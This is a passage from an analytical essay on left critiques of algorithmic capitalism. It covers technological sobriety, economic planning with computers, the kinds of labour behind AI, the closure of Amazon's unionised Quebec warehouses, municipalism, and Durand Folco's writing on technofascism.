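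Ranking uses of computation is harder than ranking buildings, though. Hydro-Québec could single out cryptocurrency mines because they do only one thing, and in 2022 it asked to stop allocating power to them. An ordinary data centre may serve a hospital and an advertising firm at the same time. To tell these uses apart, a public body would need cloud companies to report what their customers do, which is a kind of surveillance. Refused projects can also move to places that burn gas for power, so a limit in Quebec, where nearly all electricity comes from dams, could raise emissions elsewhere.

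### Planning with less computing

Planning conflicts with sobriety less than it seems to, at least in the arithmetic it requires. Suppose an economy has ten million products and each directly uses a hundred others. Cockshott and Cottrell's table then has a billion filled cells, and thirty rounds of the calculation take about 60 billion multiplications and additions. The graphics card in Nowakowski's comparison could do that in seconds, whereas training Meta's largest Llama model took millions of chip-hours.

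Finding the best plan takes more work than finding the cost of each product. The usual method is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich proposed in 1939 for problems such as finding the shortest delivery routes. It looks for the best result within given limits, which can include ecological ceilings. Planners who worked with broad categories of goods could still do this with far less computing power than an AI company has.

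Data is the bigger problem. A plan can run on monthly accounts with little new equipment, but predicting what each household will want next week requires the sensors and profiles that the authors want to get rid of. A technosober plan would therefore have to be slower and coarser, and rely on stocks of goods and public meetings to correct its mistakes. That might work for water and housing. It would work poorly for fashion, which Durand Folco's 2015 scheme wouldn't plan.

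### Cédric Durand's middle path

The French economist Cédric Durand has a more favourable view of digital tools. In *Planifier à l'âge des algorithmes*, he and the sociologist Razmig Keucheyan argue that the internet, algorithms and big data could help fix some of planning's main deficiencies. Cédric Durand also rejects the idea that capitalism has permanently marked these technologies, and wants to redeploy them against the ecological crisis, according to the publisher's description of his book *Beyond Techno-Feudalism: The Path to Cyber-Ecosocialism* in INDEP's *New Book by Cédric Durand on Cyber-Ecosocialism and Ecological Planning* (2026).

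His reasons concern what prices don't measure, such as whether a forest is recovering or how much water a region can spare. Cédric Durand and Keucheyan draw on the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who wanted planners to calculate in kind, using tonnes and hectares instead of money. Computers are well suited to tracking so many different quantities at once.

In an essay for the New Left Review's blog Sidecar, Cédric Durand (2023) places himself between two Marxists. Matthew Huber wants a huge expansion of clean technology under public planning, which Cédric Durand thinks puts too much faith in the wisdom of future socialist leaders. Kohei Saito, a Japanese philosopher who defends "degrowth communism", argues that capitalists developed their technology to control workers and that a free society cannot simply take it over. Cédric Durand answers that abandoning this technology would undo the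 specialisation of work, causing productivity to fall drastically and living standards to collapse. He would tolerate inherited technology, and some alienation at work, only as far as they serve ends that people have chosen democratically.

His criticism is aimed at Saito and only partly fits Durand Folco, who would keep computers for important uses. The Gorz passage in the 2015 essay even calls for high productivity in necessary work, to give people more free time. But chips are a problem for a technosober economy. An advanced chip factory can cost more than $20 billion, and manufacturers recover that money by selling enormous numbers of chips. A society that bought far fewer would pay much more for each, or depend on demand from countries that buy more to keep the factories running.

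Grevet counts Cédric Durand among the "verticalists", who let orders from above dominate the economy even if the people below have some say in drafting them. Cockshott and Cottrell clearly fit this description, since professional economists would write their plans, a jury would choose between them, and citizens would vote directly only on the largest questions. With Cédric Durand, the risk arises when planners separate real needs from artificial ones. Khalfa points out that he and Keucheyan warn against a "dictatorship over needs" and yet propose one computer per household. That might not be enough for a couple who both work from home. Durand Folco leaves such choices to public debate, which is safer but gives planners less guidance.

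### Whether new owners would be enough

Ouellet thinks the problem starts earlier, in the design of the technology, because the need to make capital grow shaped AI from the beginning. Durand Folco and Martineau, by contrast, say that the problem is not AI in itself, and so treat it as more or less neutral, something that better owners could put to better use. Ouellet traces AI to cybernetics, the wartime science of control and communication, which the American military and industry then funded. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, drew on Hayek, so planners who hope to refute Hayek with machine learning would be using tools based partly on his ideas.

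A technique's origins alone don't determine which kind of economy can use it. Kantorovich devised linear programming in a planned economy, and capitalist airlines now use it to schedule their crews. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, borrowed Hayek's idea that people decide with limited information. But as Ouellet himself notes, Simon concluded that an economy of large corporations needs some central planning and that AI could do it. Ouellet is more convincing about systems whose purpose depends on their design. A feed that learns from every click to keep people scrolling would need a different goal and much less data before a public owner could justify running it.

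Durand Folco was closer to Ouellet in 2015. He called technology the main obstacle between Marxists and the degrowth movement. He quoted Marx's complaint that the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines, had not learned to distinguish the machine from its capitalist use, and presented the complaint as a sign of Marx's faith in industry. The book's sentence about AI draws much the same distinction as Marx did.

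Ouellet also remarks that the authors end up with "a certain form of degrowth", and takes this as a sign that they don't believe in a technological way out either. Their position is more consistent than he suggests, because a data centre uses the same electricity whoever owns it, which is reason enough to build fewer of them. Electricity use is not enough to decide which systems to keep. The 2015 essay offers a better guide in the social critic Ivan Illich, who asked that a tool be efficient without reducing people's autonomy, create neither slaves nor masters, and widen what a person can do. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines might pass this test, but a nationalised cloud service that every clinic had to use probably would not.

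## Workers, social movements and cities as agents of change

Anyone seeking a cap on data centres or a public telephone network has to overcome opposition from some of the world's richest companies. Durand Folco and Martineau's writing on labour suggests that the workers those companies depend on could do this. In two books of his own, Durand Folco puts more weight on cities and, since 2025, on resistance to the far right.

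### Four kinds of algorithmic labour

Martineau and Durand Folco don't expect AI to eliminate work, because automating one task tends to create others for people to do. They call all the work that algorithms depend on "algorithmic labour" and divide it into four kinds.

Digital labour is work done on or for platforms, such as driving for Uber or labelling images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The median worker on Mechanical Turk earns less than two dollars an hour. Martineau and Durand Folco also include the platforms' well-paid engineers and, more controversially, anyone who posts or rates things online.

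Extractive labour supplies the minerals. In Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, miners dig up coltan, the source of the tantalum in nearly every electronic device. Some work for themselves, while armed groups force others to dig at gunpoint. Industrial labour turns the minerals into devices, for example at Foxconn's complex in Shenzhen, China. The authors report that more than 430,000 people work there, regularly for 72 hours a week. After a wave of suicides in 2010, the company barred the dormitory windows and put up safety nets.

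Domestic labour is the cooking, cleaning and caring that keeps people able to work. Apps such as Care.com now sell it by the job, and devices such as Amazon's Alexa collect data while they help with it. The authors discuss people who shout at Alexa, which may spare an overworked maid some of the family's bad temper but may also make it seem normal to shout at whoever does the housework. A reviewer for a Canadian labour history journal thought the book was particularly strong on work. The reviewer was surprised, however, that it tied emotional labour so closely to home devices, since scholars of media and education had studied it more widely.

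Most of the struggles Martineau and Durand Folco describe involve digital labour. Volunteers who ran AOL's online communities sued the company, and unpaid contributors to the Huffington Post also demanded pay. Uber and Lyft drivers have sought recognition as employees, and some have tried to form unions. Martineau and Durand Folco adopt the historian E. P. Thompson's idea that a class forms when people fight together, so they see the fight for recognition as an important step in itself.

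They say much less about how miners or assembly workers organise. Ouellet complains that their approach portrays people as victims with fixed identities and capacities to resist, a criticism that fits their account of miners better than their account of drivers.

The groups also want different things. A driver may want an employment contract, while a Congolese miner needs a good price for coltan. Technological sobriety would mean making fewer phones, so the miner would lose income and the Foxconn worker would lose a job unless richer countries paid for alternatives. An alliance between them would have to deal with this conflict.

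### Users and the power to refuse

Martineau and Durand Folco count posting as labour because platforms profit from it in several ways. A photograph of a face posted on Facebook gives other users something to look at, adds to the company's data and can help train facial recognition software. Ouellet objects that only wage workers create value in Marx's sense, and that Facebook merely collects a rent.

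If he is right, users could still have some bargaining power. Tenants create no value by living in their flats, but a rent strike can hurt a landlord. Users' power depends on whether they can act together, and for long enough, to withhold something the company needs.

Reddit's moderators, the volunteers who run the site's discussion groups, tried this in June 2023. They closed more than 8,000 groups to protest new charges that were driving popular outside apps out of business. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their groups closed. Most of the groups reopened, and the company kept the charges. Much as Martineau and Durand Folco describe, the site could hardly do without the moderators' work, but Reddit owned the site and could replace them.

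Ouellet's argument matters more for what users should demand. Workers usually ask for pay, but pay for data would be tiny. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $50 per daily user, so users would each get at most that much for the year even if the company gave them all of it. Limits on what data companies may collect would probably help users more.

If value comes from wage workers, their strikes matter most. Many work for subcontractors, like the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI, and a company can move these contracts to another country.

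### Amazon's warehouses in Quebec

A warehouse is harder to move because it has to be near its customers. Amazon's dispute with its workers in Laval, just north of Montreal, began after Durand Folco and Martineau's book came out and is a good test of what paid workers can achieve.

*Amazon attaque le droit du travail et Postes Canada* (Chapdelaine and Gallié, 2026) describes the conditions behind the union drive. American documents from 2019 show that Amazon's software measured each employee's productivity and could issue warnings and dismissal notices without a supervisor's input. One Laval worker estimated that more than 90% of colleagues there were immigrants, including many refugees and students.

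Quebec's labour tribunal certified the Laval union on 10 May 2024 without a vote, because Quebec law doesn't require one when enough workers sign union cards. It was the first union at an Amazon site in Canada. St-Amour (2026), in *Laval*, reports that there were 230 employees. They joined the Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), a large Quebec union federation.

According to the CSN, Amazon denied its unionized workers a raise of $1.50 an hour that it had given workers at its non-union warehouses, and on 16 January 2025 it offered them no raise. Six days later, the company announced that it would close all seven of its Quebec sites.

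Estimates of the job losses differ. Chapdelaine and Gallié count about 2,000 Amazon employees, nearly 300 of them union members, and at least 1,500 others, including those who delivered the parcels. Boudreau (2026) gives a total of about 4,500 in *Québec continue sa relation avec Amazon malgré une directive*. The gap probably comes from different counts of the delivery drivers, who worked for subcontractors.

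Amazon said it was returning to a cheaper and more efficient model, in which other companies handle its deliveries, as they did before it opened its own sites in Quebec. The unions think it wanted to avoid a collective agreement. If negotiations had failed, an arbitrator could have imposed one, and it would have been Amazon's first in North America. Both explanations may be true, since a union contract would have made subcontracting cheaper by comparison. Given the timing, the union very likely played some part in the decision.

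The CSN asked the labour tribunal to order the closures reversed, according to Connect CRE's *CSN Formally Asks Tribunal to Order Reopening of Amazon Warehouses*. HR Reporter's *Workers' rights in spotlight as Amazon faces Quebec tribunal* identifies the legal basis as section 12 of Quebec's labour code, which forbids employers from hindering a union. Hearings began in September 2025, and no ruling on the closures is known.

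Amazon also fought the certification. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec Superior Court rejects Amazon's unionization-related challenge* (2026) reports that the company thought the lack of a secret vote violated the workers' freedom of association. The tribunal ruled in October 2024 that Amazon had no standing to invoke that right on their behalf. On 16 October 2026, the Superior Court upheld that decision, confirming the union's right to represent workers at the warehouse, which had been closed for 20 months.

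An older case suggests that even a legal victory over the closures might change little. Walmart closed its store in Jonquière, Quebec, in 2005, the year after its workers unionised. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada found that the closure had broken the labour code. The workers could claim compensation, but the store stayed closed.

Amazon still needs people in Quebec to move its parcels. These workers have some leverage, but only if a collective agreement still applies when Amazon shifts the work to subcontractors. A 1934 Quebec law provides for this by letting the government extend a collective agreement to a whole trade, as it has for security guards. But the law requires an existing agreement, and the closures prevented one at Laval.

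Governments have leverage too. Chapdelaine and Gallié cite an estimate that Amazon had benefited from $250 million in public aid, electricity discounts and contracts, and say the federal and provincial governments asked for almost nothing in return. Amazon also kept its cloud business in Quebec. The province's Treasury Board responded to the closures with a directive, but Boudreau reported in November 2026 that Quebec was still doing business with the company.

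### The city as a starting point

Durand Folco's *À nous la ville !* ("The city is ours!", 2017) starts from where people live instead of where they work. Its subtitle calls it a treatise on municipalism, a strategy for democratic and economic change that begins with the self-governing town or city. This strategy could reach people a workplace union would miss, such as pensioners, or drivers who never meet one another.

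The American social theorist Murray Bookchin developed the best-known version of municipalism, which is an important influence on Durand Folco. In his model, residents set policy in neighbourhood assemblies open to all of them. The assemblies send delegates to a citywide council, and cities send delegates to a wider confederation. These delegates coordinate and carry out the assemblies' decisions, and the assemblies can recall delegates who ignore their instructions.

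Bookchin wanted the assemblies to control the local economy as well. Durand Folco gives commons a larger role. A city could, for example, hand an empty building to a housing cooperative and let its members run it. A movement usually has to win elections first, as the citizens' platform Barcelona en Comú did in 2015. A federation of towns would handle what one town can't manage alone, such as a regional bus network or software that dozens of towns need.

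A city's power over digital technology is mostly limited to what it buys and what its staff use. In 2019 San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban resembles one of Durand Folco's red lines, but it didn't apply to shops or federal agents.

A city can sometimes build infrastructure as well. Chattanooga, Tennessee, has offered fast internet access through its public electricity company since 2010, a small-scale alternative to nationalising Bell. But state law stops the company from selling internet access outside the area where it supplies power.

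Higher governments have just as much power over Canadian cities. Quebec merged all the towns on the island of Montreal in 2002, against the wishes of many residents. Cities also do not control telecommunications, privacy, competition or labour law, so even a sympathetic mayor of Laval could not have given Amazon's workers a contract.

The problem of scale is worse for AI. No city can make advanced chips or train a model like those of the largest companies, and a federation of cities probably couldn't either. Its members could share the cost of running a downloadable model, but they would still have to buy the chips from Nvidia or a competitor.

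Durand Folco has to draw on the rest of his programme to address the limits of what cities control. Cities would rely on reforms from above for what they can't control, and technological sobriety would reduce how much computing they need. This is reasonable for a city's own work, since tasks such as scheduling refuse collection don't require the most powerful AI models, but it does little about the AI that residents use on their own phones.

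Municipalism answers part of the criticism in Vultur's review. He calls the book's proposals militant and "constructivist", Hayek's word for the belief that people can redesign society according to a plan. If towns try different arrangements and copy the ones that work, society changes by trial and error, which is close to the spontaneous adjustment that Vultur values in markets.

### From leaving capitalism to resisting technofascism

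Durand Folco's *Fascisme tranquille* ("Quiet fascism") appeared in 2025. His article *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (2026), written for the Quebec journal *Possibles*, summarises two of the book's chapters. He uses "technofascism" to mean the alliance of technology billionaires with the authoritarian right in the United States.

Durand Folco argues that algorithmic capitalism was at first compatible with liberal democracy, when Silicon Valley was promising to make the world a better place. Scandals over data and disinformation then damaged its reputation, and in 2024 and 2025 its elites swung to the far right. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk all attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

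In Durand Folco's account, two ideologies hold together the alliance between Trump's movement and the technology elite. Trump's movement wants tariffs, closed borders and traditional values. The technology elite is closer to Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who thinks a king should run the state as a chief executive runs a company. Yarvin has also proposed that an elected president purge the civil service and ignore the courts. Durand Folco sees the beginning of this plan in the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Musk led in early 2025.

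His evidence comes from documents and other people's research, and it is stronger evidence that events resemble Yarvin's plan than that the plan caused them. The alliance is also less solid than the name suggests. Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025 over a budget bill.

Yarvin also wants to replace countries with a patchwork of small states run like companies, whose residents would be customers and could leave if dissatisfied. This uncomfortably resembles municipalism, which also starts from small self-governing places. Durand Folco's example is Starbase, Texas, a settlement of about 300 people, most of them employees of Musk's company SpaceX. In May 2025 they voted overwhelmingly to become a town. Durand Folco thinks Musk wanted this to get around environmental and planning rules.

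Starbase held a real vote, but people who depend on one company for their jobs will find it hard to vote against it. Local self-government therefore needs residents who can disagree without risking their livelihoods, and a federation strong enough to stop one town from polluting the next.

Durand Folco's aims are more defensive in the *Possibles* article than in the 2023 book. He calls for local mutual aid, persuasive counter-narratives and international solidarity, and he mentions the No Kings demonstrations of June 2025. He says he isn't working out a political strategy there. The same spring he wrote *Le technofascisme est parmi nous* (2026), a two-page piece for the magazine *À bâbord !* on how to confront technofascism.

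Mutual aid can help people through a strike or a wave of arrests, but it won't regulate a platform. The conclusion of the *Possibles* article doesn't mention unions, although technology workers can refuse to build what an authoritarian government wants. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees protested. But in 2024 it fired about 50 employees over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, so such refusals probably need a union's protection to last.

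The change of emphasis may also attract new allies. In 2023 Vultur found the book's anti-Americanism exasperating at times and disputed its claim that algorithmic capital serves American imperialism. The term "imperialism" is still debatable, but Trump's pressure on Canada to drop its digital services tax has made the general point easier to defend.

Institutions with no interest in anticapitalism now have their own reasons to avoid American suppliers. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on its officials, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk. A German public company develops openDesk as free software, so any city or cooperative can also use the code.
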